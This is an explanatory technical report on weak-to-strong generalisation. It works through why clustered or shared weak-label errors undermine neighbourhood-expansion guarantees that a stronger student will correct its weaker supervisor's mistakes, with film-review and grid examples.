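# Why clustered and correlated weak-label errors defeat neighbourhood expansion arguments

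## How can a student be more accurate than the labels it learns from?

Weak-to-strong generalisation occurs when a machine learning model trained on labels from a less capable source becomes more accurate than that source. A label is the answer given for a training example, such as "positive" for a film review. The less capable source is the *weak supervisor*, which can be a small model, a simple rule or a person. Its labels, right or wrong, are *weak labels*, and the more capable model trained on them is the *student*. When a weak label is wrong, the student's answer to that example is a *correction* if it is right and an *imitation* if it repeats the weak label.

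Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the name and the standard experiment in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). They first fine-tuned a small language model on the true labels for a task and collected its predictions on fresh examples. (Fine-tuning is further training of a model that has already learned from a large body of text.) They then fine-tuned a much larger model on those predictions alone. Finally, they fine-tuned another copy of the larger model on true labels. Its score is the ceiling, which measures how well the larger model could do with perfect supervision.

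The usual measure of success is *performance gap recovered* (PGR), the share of the distance between supervisor and ceiling that the student covers:

PGR = (student − weak supervisor) / (ceiling − weak supervisor)

Suppose the weak supervisor labels 70% of test reviews correctly, a student trained on true labels gets 90% right, and a student trained on the weak labels gets 85%. The weakly trained student closes 15 of the 20 points between the supervisor and the student trained on true labels, so its PGR is 0.75. A PGR of 0 means the student is only as accurate as its supervisor, and a negative PGR means it is less accurate.

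PGR is an average, so it doesn't show whether the student's remaining errors are scattered or clustered. In the example, the supervisor gets 30 of every hundred reviews wrong and the student gets 15 wrong. PGR is 0.75 whether those 15 are scattered among the reviews or are every review of one particular kind, each wrong in the same way the supervisor was wrong.

Burns and colleagues used the setup as an analogy for a problem that nobody could yet study directly. People steer current AI systems largely by judging their outputs, which works as long as they can tell good outputs from bad. If a system writes a million lines of intricate code, people may be unable to check it reliably, and their judgements would then be weak labels. In the experiment, the small model represents the human and the large model represents the more capable AI. Researchers have the true answers, so they can count the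 mistakes.

Burns and colleagues acknowledge two of the analogy's gaps. Future models will probably represent human behaviour in detail, whereas today's large models may have no features suited to imitating a small model. Imitation may therefore be easier to avoid in the experiment than with human labels. The large models were also trained on a great deal of competent human writing before the experiment, so the knowledge that the weak labels draw out may be unusually easy to elicit.

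In the 2023 experiments, GPT-4 trained on labels from a model of roughly GPT-2's ability typically recovered about half the gap on language tasks, but only about a tenth when predicting which of two chatbot replies people would prefer. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, two people spent a week tuning four earlier methods on a preference task with small open models, and their best result recovered 23% of the gap. Nine AI agents working on the same task reached 97%. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a shorter account of the same project, reports that the agents' best method recovered 94% on new mathematics data and 47% on new coding data. It also reports no statistically significant gain from a trial on a production model. A theory of correction therefore has to explain why it can be nearly complete in one setting and almost absent in another.

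### Why correction is puzzling

Training pushes the student towards agreement with the weak labels. A student that agreed with all of them, on both old and new examples, would repeat every mistake and score a PGR of 0. Burns and colleagues point out that plain training should produce such a student given unlimited data. EleutherAI, which used open models to reproduce students' improvement over their labels on 21 language datasets, infers that this improvement depends on the student not learning to match the labels too well.

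So something has to stop the student from fitting the mistakes while leaving it free to fit the rest. Limited training time may do this. In *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, Oliveira and Paquette (2026) work out the effect exactly for a simple two-layer network, apart from one approximation that their simulations support. The student learns the broad components of the supervisor's predictions early and the finer components, which contain much of the error, late. If training stops at the right moment, the student's error can fall as low as the order of the square of the supervisor's. For example, a supervisor with error 0.1, on a scale where the target has size 1, could have a student with error near 0.01. If training never stops, the student ends up identical to the supervisor. Limiting the amount of data can have a similar effect.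 *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) cites large studies of language models in which adding more and more teacher-labelled examples eventually eliminated the benefit.

Another possible explanation is what the student learned in pretraining. EleutherAI argues that the weak labels are better evidence for the supervisor's flawed habits than for the truth, but that the pretrained student starts with a strong prior towards the truth. Neighbourhood expansion proofs make a version of this idea precise, in which the prior lies in which inputs the student treats as similar.

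### A keyword rule for film reviews

Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, use an example simple enough to follow by hand. The task is to decide whether a film review is positive or negative. The weak supervisor is a rule with two clauses: if the review contains "incredible", label it positive; if it contains "horrible", label it negative. A review with neither word gets no label, and for simplicity no review contains both. (In their experiment on real reviews from the film site IMDb, the rule compares how often each word occurs and gives no label in a tie.)

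The rule is right more often than not, but it would mislabel "It is incredible how bad this film is" as positive and "The horrible last days of the war, in a film I will never forget" as negative.

Suppose the student is a pretrained language model with a simple classifier on top. The model first turns each review into a long list of numbers, called the review's *representation*, which can be thought of as a point in space. Lang and colleagues use SentenceBERT, a model trained to place sentences with similar meanings close together. "It is incredible how bad this film is" and "This film is so bad it's horrible" share few words that matter to the rule, but their points should be near each other because both say the film is bad.

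The *neighbourhood* of a review is the set of inputs that count as close to it. It can be every review within a fixed distance in the representation, or every fluent paraphrase. The theory requires only that if one review is a neighbour of another, the second is also a neighbour of the first.

A *robust student* gives a review and its neighbours the same answer. Older proofs required this without exception around most or all inputs. Lang and colleagues prove a version of their result that requires only that the student's answers rarely differ, on average, between a review and a randomly chosen neighbour. A trained classifier can plausibly meet this standard even if, for any given review, someone could search for and find an unusual paraphrase that flips its answer.

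Suppose the review "It is incredible how bad this film is" is wrongly labelled "positive" and has nine neighbours, all negative reviews that use the word "horrible" and are correctly labelled "negative". A robust student must give all ten reviews the same answer. It disagrees with nine weak labels if it answers "positive", but with only one if it answers "negative". Training favours fewer disagreements, so the student answers "negative" and classifies all ten reviews correctly, including the mislabelled one.

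The argument assumes that the student gives neighbouring reviews the same answer. If it could treat each review separately, it could agree with all ten labels and keep the mistake. The argument also assumes that neighbours have the same true answer, which is reasonable for paraphrases but less so for reviews that merely lie close together. The formal version turns "has many neighbours with the other kind of label" into a measurable condition called *expansion*.

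On the IMDb reviews, the student trained on the rule's labels corrected most of the rule's mistakes on negative reviews but, on balance, none on positive ones. Among truly negative reviews that received a label, the rule was wrong on 11% and the student on 4% in the worst of five runs. Among truly positive ones, the rule was wrong on 33% and the student, again at worst, on 35%.

### Scattered and clustered errors

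The majority vote can also make the student less accurate than its labels. If eight of the ten neighbouring reviews carry the wrong label, a robust student that minimises disagreement gives the wrong answer to all ten, including the two that the supervisor labelled correctly.

Whether a student can be more accurate than its labels depends on how the wrong labels are distributed among the right ones. *Scattered errors* have mostly right labels around them. *Clustered errors* fill a region of the representation, so most neighbours of a wrong label are also wrong. The two kinds can have the same overall error rate but lead to very different student accuracy. Suppose 20% of labels are wrong, each independently of the others, and the student answers each review by majority vote among 11 neighbours with the same true answer. The vote is wrong only if at least six of the 11 labels are wrong, which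 happens about 1.2% of the time. If the same 20% instead form solid clusters, the vote is wrong throughout those clusters, and the student's error rate stays at roughly 20%.

Image classifiers showed this pattern well before research on weak-to-strong generalisation. In *The Resistance to Label Noise in K-NN and CNN*, Drory, Avidan and colleagues (2018) corrupted a fifth of the training labels in MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. When the wrong labels were spread at random, a neural network still classified close to 100% of test images correctly. When they were concentrated in groups of similar images, accuracy fell to about 80%. The network tended to predict the most common training label among images similar to the test image, which is roughly how the robust student in the argument behaves. However, the researchers introduced these errors deliberately, and a real supervisor's mistakes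 may be less evenly spread than the random errors and less tightly grouped than the concentrated ones.

### Two meanings of "correlated"

Papers on weak supervision often describe errors as correlated, and the word covers two different things.

In this report, a *systematic error* is a mistake that the supervisor makes predictably on inputs that share some feature. Drory and colleagues give the example of an annotator, sorting pictures of cats and dogs, who marks every poodle as a cat. The keyword rule is just as regular, since it gives the same review the same wrong label every time. Burns and colleagues warn that the errors of their small models depend on the example, which makes them much harder to deal with than labels flipped at random.

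Several supervisors can also make the same mistake on the same inputs, which is called a *shared error*. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer on questions they both get wrong. Agreement was higher among accurate models and among models from one developer or with a common base architecture. Models from different developers can also make correlated errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 judged which of two responses was better. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but they made the same error together at 7.7 times the rate expected if their mistakes were independent.

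Label errors can be systematic without being shared between annotators, and the reverse is also true. If only one annotator confuses poodles with cats, the error is systematic but not shared. If three annotators mislabel the same forty photographs, and those photographs have nothing in common, the errors are shared but scattered. The voting argument depends on where the wrong labels fall in the student's representation, which the rate of agreement between supervisors does not reveal.

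Systematic errors are the more obvious threat to the argument, because inputs with a common feature often lie close together. Poodles look alike, for example, so most image models will place them near each other. But whether the errors cluster depends on the student's representation as well as on the supervisor. Lang and colleagues compare their SentenceBERT student with one that sees only a bag of words, which counts each word in the review and ignores the order. The bag-of-words student can put a large positive weight on "incredible", a large negative weight on "horrible" and zero on everything else. It then matches every weak label and corrects nothing, unless the training procedure discourages this solution. Replacing "incredible" with "horrible" in a scathing review hardly changes its meaning, so SentenceBERT should keep the two versions close together. In the bag of words, the replacement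 changes the two counts that determine the weak label, so the student can separate the mislabelled negative reviews from the other negative reviews with a single threshold.

Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, prove that a student trained by linear regression on a fixed representation inherits the part of the supervisor's error that it can represent and filters out the rest. In a small worked example, they hold the average squared error of the supervisors at 5. The student's squared error is 3 when it cannot represent the largest component of the supervisor's error, and 6 when it can.

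## Why does the proof need correct labels next to wrong ones?

In a weakly supervised project, we can count how often a student disagrees with its weak labels, but we lack the true labels needed to count its actual mistakes. Lang and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a student that fits the weak labels fairly well must also be fairly accurate. This result depends on wrongly labelled examples having correctly labelled neighbours.

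### From disagreement to error

The theorem treats one true class at a time. Suppose the keyword rule labels 1,000 truly negative film reviews, 800 of them correctly and 200 wrongly. Lang and colleagues call these two groups S_good and S_bad. They write α for the share of the class that falls in S_bad, here 0.2, and assume that α is below one half. (The groups can also be finer than the true classes, as long as every example in a group has the same true answer. Then α must be below one half in each group.)

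Four more numbers describe the student's answers on these reviews:

- D is the share of all 1,000 weak labels with which the student disagrees.
- E is the share of all 1,000 reviews that the student gets wrong.
- G is the share of the correctly labelled reviews that the student gets right.
- B is the share of the wrongly labelled reviews that the student gets right, which is its rate of correction.

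When there are only two possible answers, the student disagrees with a weak label in two situations: it is wrong on a correctly labelled review, or it is right on a wrongly labelled one. So

D = (1 − α)(1 − G) + αB

E = (1 − α)(1 − G) + α(1 − B)

and subtracting one line from the other gives

E = D + α(1 − 2B)

(With three or more possible answers, the student can also disagree with a wrong label by giving a different wrong answer. That only raises D, so the right-hand side becomes an upper limit on E.)

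Suppose the supervisor gets 200 of 1,000 labels wrong and the student disagrees with 242 of the labels. The student makes 42 errors if it corrects all 200 mistakes, but 442 if it corrects none, so we can't tell much about its accuracy from the disagreement count alone. We also need B, which nobody can measure directly without knowing which labels are wrong.

By the same equation, the student's error is lower than the supervisor's only when D is less than 2αB. For instance, a student that disagrees with 200 labels has to correct more than half of the supervisor's 200 mistakes to be more accurate than the supervisor.

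### What expansion means

Expansion is the assumption that puts a floor under B. Let U be a set of correctly labelled examples, and let N(U) be all the inputs that have a neighbour in U. Expansion with parameters c and q holds if, for every relevant set U that contains more than a share q of S_good,

P(N(U) | S_bad) ≥ c · P(U | S_good)

The left side is the share of wrongly labelled examples with at least one neighbour in U. The right side is c times the share of correctly labelled examples that U contains. (Lang and colleagues use a strict inequality, which doesn't affect the argument.) If c is 0.9 and U contains 720 of the 800 correctly labelled reviews (90%), then at least 162 of the 200 wrongly labelled reviews (81%) must have a neighbour in U. The parameter q exempts small sets, which may have no wrongly labelled neighbours by chance.

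The theorem requires expansion only for sets U that come from functions the student could learn. Each such function gives one set, the correctly labelled reviews that it gets right and on which it is robust. Requiring expansion of every possible U would be too strong, because someone who knew the true labels could pick out the correctly labelled reviews with no wrongly labelled neighbours, and c would be zero for that set. A linear classifier on top of SentenceBERT can only divide the representation with a flat boundary, so it can't pick out an arbitrary set of reviews.

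Expansion therefore depends on the data, the supervisor's mistakes, the choice of neighbourhood and the student. A more flexible student can generate more sets, and one of these may have hardly any wrongly labelled neighbours. Checking every subset exactly is coNP-complete, so no efficient algorithm is known. But Lang and colleagues prove that, for only the sets a limited student can generate, c can be estimated reliably from a finite sample, provided there is some way to produce neighbours. The estimate still requires true labels, because c depends on which examples are in S_bad.

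The neighbours don't have to be in the training set. Expansion concerns the whole population of possible inputs, and a supervisor such as the keyword rule would label a review the same way whether or not it was in the training data. In *Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data*, Wei, Shen and colleagues (2020) searched everything a generative model could produce and found close, correctly classified neighbours for typical misclassified images. The nearest images in a training set of 100,000 were much further away. A training set can therefore look sparse even when expansion holds.

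### The proof, step by step

The theorem assumes a student that fits the weak labels moderately well and is strictly robust on most inputs. The inputs where the student disagrees with the weak label or is not robust must make up at most a share 1 − q − α of the class.

1. Let V be the correctly labelled examples on which the student is both right and robust.

2. V is large enough for expansion to apply. The correctly labelled examples make up 1 − α of the class. Even if every disagreement and every failure of robustness falls among them, a share q of the class is left. As a fraction of S_good, that is q/(1 − α), which is more than q. (The printed proof multiplies by 1 − α here where it should divide, but the conclusion stands.)

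3. By expansion, at least a share c · P(V | S_good) of the wrongly labelled examples have a neighbour in V.

4. Take one of these wrongly labelled examples and its neighbour in V. The student gives both the same answer, because it is robust at the neighbour. That answer is right for the neighbour, and both examples belong to the same true class, so it is right for the wrongly labelled example as well.

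5. The student is therefore right on at least that share of S_bad:

B ≥ c · P(V | S_good)

This is inequality (3) in the paper. Lang and colleagues point out that it is already a correction result, because on each of these examples the student is right and the weak label is wrong.

Inequality (3) is also the step that fails when errors cluster. The error rate α does not depend on where the wrong labels are, and their position enters the proof only through c, in step 3. If few wrongly labelled examples have neighbours in V, the right answers cannot spread to the rest, and the inequality gives only a lower bound on B that is close to zero.

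Step 4 needs only one neighbour in V for each wrongly labelled example. A majority of correct labels, like the nine that outvoted one wrong label in the earlier example, matters before that, when the student fits the labels. Fitting them makes the student right on most of S_good because correct labels outnumber wrong ones in the class. Once the student is right on those examples, strict robustness carries the answer across any single link.

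### The bound

The rest is algebra. Suppose first that the student is robust everywhere, so that V contains every correctly labelled example that the student gets right. Then inequality (3) becomes B ≥ cG. The student's accuracy on the whole class is

1 − E = (1 − α)G + αB

Since G is at most B/c, this rearranges to

B ≥ c′(1 − E), where c′ = c / (1 − α + cα)

So c′ converts expansion into a statement about overall accuracy: the student's rate of correction is at least c′ times its accuracy on the class. Putting this into E = D + α(1 − 2B) and solving for E gives the theorem's bound. If the student fails to be robust on a share ρ of the class, one extra term appears:

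E ≤ [D − α(2c′ − 1) + 2c′αρ] / (1 − 2c′α)

Return to the 1,000 negative reviews, with α = 0.2 and c = 0.9. Suppose the student is robust everywhere and right on 720 of the 800 correctly labelled reviews. Expansion guarantees at least 162 corrections. If it makes exactly 162, it disagrees with 80 correct labels and 162 wrong ones, which gives D = 0.242. Here c′ is 0.9/0.98, or about 0.918, and the bound is

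E ≤ (0.242 − 0.167) / 0.633 ≈ 0.118

A direct count gives the same result. The student makes 80 errors on correctly labelled reviews and leaves 38 of the supervisor's mistakes uncorrected, for a total of 118 errors, compared with the supervisor's 200. If the student failed to be robust on 2% of the reviews and D stayed the same, the bound would rise to about 13%.

Now set c to zero. Then c′ is zero as well, every term that could lower the bound disappears, and what remains is

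E ≤ D + α

For the same student this is 44.2%, more than twice the supervisor's error rate. The inequality needs no theorem, because a student can be wrong on a review only if it disagrees with the weak label or the weak label is wrong. Its error rate therefore can't exceed the sum of its disagreement rate and the supervisor's error rate. This holds for every student, including one that copies the supervisor perfectly, which has D = 0 and E = α.

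When c is near zero, the theorem no longer guarantees that the student will correct its supervisor's mistakes. The student may still correct them because training stopped early, or for some other reason that the theorem leaves out.

### When the student is robust only on average

The average-case version of the theorem allows exceptions up to a tolerance η. A student is *η-robust* at an input if its answer changes on at most a fraction η of that input's neighbours, weighted by their probability. If the student's answers to an input and a randomly chosen neighbour differ 1% of the time on average, then the student fails to be 10%-robust on at most 10% of inputs.

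With this tolerance, a single link between a correct label and a wrong one is no longer enough. Suppose 5% of the neighbours of the correctly labelled reviews are wrongly labelled, and η is 10%. The student could copy all of those wrong labels, make no other mistakes on the neighbours, and still count as η-robust at every correctly labelled review. The proof therefore uses a stricter quantity, *robust expansion*, which measures how much of S_bad the set U still reaches after a share η of U's links is removed in the most damaging way. If links to wrongly labelled examples make up no more than η of the total, robust expansion is zero. A few links at the edge of a region of mistakes can therefore satisfy the ordinary definition of expansion but add nothing to robust expansion.

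The bag-of-words student described earlier shows why the theorem needs a robustness condition as well as an expansion condition. If neighbours are paraphrases, many correctly labelled reviews have wrongly labelled neighbours, since a paraphrase can swap "horrible" for "incredible". But the swap also flips this student's answer, so the student is not robust at those reviews. They therefore fall outside V, and the student's correct answers on them don't carry over to their wrongly labelled neighbours.

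### The same demand in co-training and self-training

Expansion arguments predate research on weak-to-strong generalisation and come partly from *co-training*, in which two learners see different parts of each example and label examples for each other. One learner might see the words on a web page while the other sees the text of links pointing to it. The original theory assumed that the two parts are statistically independent within a true class. Lang and colleagues show that this is the case c = 1, q = 0 of their theorem when the weak labels depend only on the links and the student sees only the words. Within a class, the chance that a page's weak label is wrong then doesn't depend on the page's words, so the student sees wrong labels mixed evenly among correct ones.

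*Co-Training and Expansion* (Balcan, Blum and Yang, 2004) replaced independence with a weaker condition. The probability that exactly one learner is confident about an example must be at least a fixed fraction of the smaller of two other probabilities, that both are confident and that neither is. Otherwise the learners may run out of examples on which one can help the other. Balcan and colleagues call the condition necessary "in some sense", but say that a few sets that fail to expand may do no harm if training is unlikely to encounter them. Their proof assumes that a learner is never "confident but wrong", so it covers how correct labels spread to unlabelled examples but not how they replace wrong ones. When they relaxed this assumption in simulations by linking some examples to the opposite class, wrong labels also spread along the links, and overall accuracy rose at first, then fell.

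Wei and colleagues do allow wrong labels. They study *self-training*, in which a model learns from labels that an earlier model predicted, and their argument starts from a set of wrongly labelled examples. If a robust student imitates the labels there, it must also be wrong on the set's correctly labelled neighbours, and so disagree with their labels. If those neighbours outnumber the mistakes, imitation creates more disagreements than it avoids, so a student that fits the labels closely enough can't be imitating wrong labels on a large scale. In the example of 1,000 reviews, any sizeable set of wrongly labelled reviews would need a larger set of correctly labelled neighbours. Lang and colleagues instead need sets of correctly labelled reviews to have wrongly labelled neighbours. Any c above zero guarantees them some correction, although a small c guarantees very little.

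Real data can satisfy one condition without the other. For positive film reviews, Lang and colleagues measured some expansion from correct labels to wrong ones, but too little in the other direction for Wei and colleagues' argument to apply.

The main theorem of Wei and colleagues uses a simpler and stronger assumption. Wrong labels must make up less than a third of each class, and any set no larger than the largest such share must have a neighbourhood that is more than three times its size or covers the whole class. The mistakes in a class, taken together, must therefore have more than twice as many correctly labelled neighbours as there are mistakes. This rules out, before training begins, the case where all of a class's mistakes lie in an isolated pocket. Wei and colleagues also assume that few neighbours belong to different true classes. Lang and colleagues don't assume this separately,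 but a student that answers correctly on both sides of a class boundary is not robust there, which increases ρ.

Later work keeps the requirement but applies it to a narrower set of examples. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens* (Shin, Cooper and Sala, 2024) divides the useful patterns in the data into easy ones, which the supervisor can use, and hard ones, which only the student can use. Its theorem requires correctly labelled examples that contain both kinds of pattern to have neighbours among the wrongly labelled examples that contain only the hard kind.

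## What happens to the guarantee when wrong labels sit together?

The error rate α measures how many labels are wrong, while the expansion parameter c depends on where the wrong labels are. We can see how much of the guarantee comes from their position by moving them around inside one class while keeping their number fixed.

### Four hundred mistakes on a grid

In this example, 10,000 inputs with the same true answer are arranged on a 100 by 100 grid. The grid wraps around at the edges, and each point's neighbours are the other 24 points in the 5 by 5 square centred on it. The weak supervisor labels 400 points wrongly, so its error rate α is 0.04.

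A student that copies every weak label fits its training labels perfectly and repeats all 400 mistakes. The theorem can exclude this student only if the student isn't robust, so we need to count the points with at least one neighbour that the student labels differently.

Suppose first that the errors are scattered at random. A correctly labelled point is robust only if all 24 of its neighbours are also correctly labelled, which has probability 0.96^24, or about 37.5%. So the copying student is non-robust at about 6,000 of the 9,600 correctly labelled points. It is also non-robust at practically all of the 400 wrongly labelled points, because each almost certainly has a correctly labelled neighbour. That is about 6,400 points in total, or 64% of the class.

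Now suppose the 400 errors fill a 20 by 20 block. Only points within two steps of the block's edge have neighbours on the other side. These points form a ring of 24² − 20² = 176 outside the block and a ring of 20² − 16² = 144 inside it. The copying student is therefore non-robust at 320 points, or 3.2% of the class. The other 256 errors, in the middle of the block, have no correctly labelled neighbour.

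| | Scattered errors | One 20 by 20 block |
|---|---|---|
| Points where the copying student is non-robust | about 6,400 (64%) | 320 (3.2%) |
| Wrong labels with no correct neighbour | almost certainly none | 256 of 400 |
| Share of correctly labelled points where the copying student is robust | about 38% | 98% |
| Non-robust points per copied mistake | about 16 | 0.8 |

In the block case, a student can give the same answer at a point and all of its neighbours for 97% of points, which would count as robust by most ordinary standards, and still repeat every mistake in the weak labels.

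### The copying student breaks expansion

Expansion has to hold for every set V that a possible student generates, where V contains the correctly labelled points on which that student is right and robust. For the copying student, these are the correctly labelled points whose neighbours are all correctly labelled. If any neighbour had a wrong label, the student would copy it and give the two points different answers.

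This V has no wrongly labelled neighbours, however the errors are arranged. Expansion requires V to reach at least c times its own share of the wrong labels, so c is zero for any student flexible enough to copy its supervisor, unless V is small enough to be exempt under the parameter q.

In the scattered case, V contains about 38% of the correctly labelled points, so q has to be at least 0.38. The theorem then applies to students whose disagreements and failures of robustness cover at most 1 − q − α of the class, which is about 58%. The copying student is non-robust at 64% of points and doesn't qualify. A student that answers every point correctly does qualify, because it disagrees with only 4% of the labels and is robust everywhere. If these are the only two possible students, c is 1 and the bound for the correct one is zero. (A student that could also copy some of the errors and correct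 the rest would generate further sets, and these would force q up or c down.)

In the block case, V contains 98% of the correctly labelled points. Exempting V requires q to be at least 0.98, which makes 1 − q − α negative. A student's share of disagreements cannot be negative, so the theorem then applies to no student. If q is lower, c is zero and the bound reduces to D + α.

When Lang and colleagues estimate c, however, they consider only students that the training procedure would produce from some training sample. If training never produces the copying student, its V doesn't have to expand.

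That is of limited help, because the block also restricts c for a student that answers everything correctly. For this student, V is all 9,600 correctly labelled points, which have neighbours among only 144 of the 400 errors, so c is at most 0.36. With α = 0.04 and D = 0.04, the theorem's bound on the student's error is then 5.2%, which is higher than the supervisor's 4% error rate even though the student makes no errors.

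The version of the theorem for students that are robust only on average is even stricter. The correctly labelled points have 9,600 × 24 = 230,400 links to neighbours. About 9,200 of these (4%) lead to wrong labels when the errors are scattered, but only 1,164 (0.5%) do when the errors form a block. Suppose we tolerate exceptions on 1% of links. In the block case, removing 1% of the links is enough to cut off all 400 errors, so robust expansion is zero. In the scattered case, each error has about 23 links to correct labels, so removing 1% of the links cuts off only about a quarter of the errors.

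### How strongly must training favour robustness?

The copying student does give up some robustness, so a training procedure that penalises non-robustness might still reject it. Suppose that training minimises

D + λR

where R is the share of points at which the student is non-robust and λ is the weight of the penalty. The correct student scores 0.04, since it disagrees with 4% of the labels and is robust everywhere. The copying student scores 0.64λ when the errors are scattered and 0.032λ when they form a block. Correcting everything therefore beats copying everything once λ passes 0.04/0.64, or about 0.06, in the scattered case. In the block case, λ has to pass 0.04/0.032 = 1.25, which is 20 times as much.

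The threshold also grows with the size of the cluster, because copying a larger cluster creates more non-robust points in total but fewer per error. A square block with sides of k points contains k² errors, but the copying student is non-robust at only 16k points, which lie along the edge, so the threshold is k/16. For a 40 by 40 block, λ would have to exceed 2.5.

Correcting only part of the 20 by 20 block doesn't help the student either. If it corrects the outer part and keeps the middle 10 by 10 square of mistakes, its predictions differ from 300 labels and are non-robust at 160 points. At λ = 1.25, the total is 300 + 1.25 × 160 = 500, compared with 400 for either copying or correcting the whole block. So this kind of training would tend to either keep or remove the whole block.

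The objective that Wei and colleagues analyse gives non-robustness 2c/(c + 1) times the weight of disagreement, where c is their expansion factor. Their theorem needs c to be above 3, so the relative weight lies between 1.5 and 2. This would be enough to correct the block if robustness were measured over the whole neighbourhood, but they measure it over a shorter distance. They count two inputs as neighbours if the small regions around them overlap, so a 5 by 5 neighbourhood on the grid corresponds to testing robustness over a 3 by 3 square. The copying student is then non-robust at only 160 points in the block case, which raises the threshold to 2.5, and the objective favours copying. With scattered errors the threshold on this measure is about 0.13, so the objective strongly favours correction.

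This doesn't contradict the theorem, because its assumption fails here. The block and its neighbours together make up 24² = 576 points, which is 1.44 times the block, far short of the required factor of 3. A looser version of the proof requires only that sets of wrongly labelled points have enough correctly labelled neighbours. The block fails that as well, since its 400 mistakes have only 176 correct neighbours between them, compared with about 6,000 for the scattered errors.

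A student that was robust at all 10,000 points on the grid would correct the block no matter how the errors were arranged. Any point can be reached from any other through a chain of neighbours, so the student would have to give every point the same answer, and the right answer would win by 9,600 labels to 400. The block can remain uncorrected only because the theorem, and any realistic training procedure, has to allow some points where the student is not robust, and a thin ring of them around the block is enough.

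### Is a flat grid a fair test?

A cluster shields more of its errors from correct neighbours in two dimensions than in many. In the block, 16/20 of the width in each direction is out of reach of the edge, so 0.8² = 64% of the errors have no correct neighbour. In a ten-dimensional block of the same width, only 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, of the errors would have none. Nearly every point in a high-dimensional block is near one of its faces, and the representations inside language models have hundreds or thousands of dimensions.

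Wei and colleagues give a stronger example, in which each class is a single round cloud of points, a Gaussian distribution, in a high-dimensional space. They show that, with a neighbourhood radius that is small compared with the typical size of a data point, any set containing up to 16% of a class has a neighbourhood at least six times as large as itself. This includes the most tightly clustered set of mistakes a supervisor could make, so clustering alone doesn't defeat the argument in such a cloud.

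However, a real class may consist of several disjoint subpopulations rather than a single cloud, as the class of dogs consists of breeds. Cai, Gao and colleagues (2021) raise this objection in *A Theory of Label Propagation for Subpopulation Shift*, and therefore assume expansion only within each subpopulation. If the supervisor mislabels a whole subpopulation, and no neighbours connect it to the rest of the class, expansion cannot correct the mistakes, however many dimensions the data has.

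The damaging clusters of wrong labels are those with few links to the rest of their class. A cluster can have few links because its edge is short, as with a block on a flat grid, or because there is a gap around it, as with a separate subpopulation.

### When some of the mistakes are cut off

A second example sets the shape of the cluster aside and keeps only the links. Suppose that a fraction β of the wrong labels are *isolated*: they have no correctly labelled neighbours and no links to the other wrong labels either. The remaining wrong labels are well surrounded by correct ones. (The isolated errors must be unlinked from the surrounded ones as well, because otherwise a student that treated the two groups differently would not be robust.)

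The set of all correctly labelled examples can reach at most the surrounded errors, which make up a share 1 − β of the total, so c is at most 1 − β.

Consider a student that is robust everywhere, gets every correctly labelled example right and corrects only the surrounded errors. It disagrees with the weak labels on a share α(1 − β) of the class. Its actual error rate is αβ, because the only mistakes left are the isolated ones. To find the theorem's bound, we set c to its largest possible value, which gives

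c′ = (1 − β) / (1 − αβ)

With D = α(1 − β) and no failures of robustness, the numerator of the bound becomes

D − α(2c′ − 1) = αβ(1 − 2α + αβ) / (1 − αβ)

and the denominator becomes

1 − 2αc′ = (1 − 2α + αβ) / (1 − αβ)

Dividing one by the other gives αβ, which equals the student's actual error rate. The table shows the results for a supervisor that mislabels 200 of 1,000 examples, so α is 0.2.

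| Isolated share of the errors (β) | Largest possible c | Student's disagreement (D) | Bound, and actual error (αβ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 20% | 0% |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 15% | 5% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 0 | 0% | 20% |

The supervisor is equally accurate in every row. If none of its mistakes are isolated, a robust student that fits the labels this well must be right about everything, but if all of them are isolated, the student may copy its supervisor exactly. These two extremes match Drory and colleagues' MNIST results for random and concentrated errors.

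In the table, the student that disagrees least with its labels makes the most errors, so anyone who took low disagreement as a sign of successful training would prefer the copy.

A penalty on non-robustness has no effect on the isolated errors. On the grid, a large enough λ stopped the student from copying the block, because copying it meant changing answers somewhere along the edge, where the penalty applied. An isolated group has no such edge, so the student can copy it and remain perfectly robust while reducing its disagreement by αβ. Copying is therefore better under this training objective at every value of λ.

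### When most labels in a region are wrong

In both examples so far, the student at worst repeated the supervisor's mistakes. Where most labels in a region are wrong, they outvote the correct ones, and the student makes new mistakes on points the supervisor labelled correctly. This can happen even while the student becomes more accurate overall.

Suppose 1,000 reviews share one true class, and 200 of them have wrong labels. A pocket of 100 reviews has no links to the rest, and 70 of its labels are wrong. The other 130 errors are spread thinly among the remaining 900 reviews. Within each of these two groups, the student gives every review the same answer.

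Outside the pocket, the right answer disagrees with 130 labels and the wrong answer with 770, so the student chooses the right answer and corrects all 130 mistakes. Inside the pocket, the right answer disagrees with 70 labels and the wrong answer with only 30, so the student chooses the wrong answer and overturns the supervisor's 30 correct labels. The student's accuracy in the pocket is therefore zero, compared with the supervisor's 30%.

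The student still does better than the supervisor overall, making 100 errors instead of 200. If the ceiling is 100% accuracy, it has recovered half the performance gap.

The theorem also holds when we treat the 1,000 reviews as one group. The student is right on 770 of the 800 correctly labelled reviews, and 130 of the 200 mislabelled reviews are neighbours of those 770. This gives a c of about 0.68 and a bound of 10%, which is the student's true error rate. The calculation does not show that the remaining errors are all in one place.

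Each of the 200 wrongly labelled points in this example can have a correctly labelled neighbour. The 70 in the pocket share 30 such neighbours, but these don't help correct the student's errors on the 70, because the student gets those 30 wrong too. This is why the definition of V includes only points that the student gets right.

We can also apply the theorem to groups finer than the true classes, but the supervisor's error rate must be below one half in each. If we treat the pocket as its own group, its error rate is 0.7 and the theorem doesn't apply to it. For the other 900 reviews, α is about 0.14, c is 1 and the bound is zero. The finer division gives a better guarantee for most of the reviews but none for the pocket. It doesn't change the student, and to find the right division we would need to know something about where the supervisor is usually wrong.

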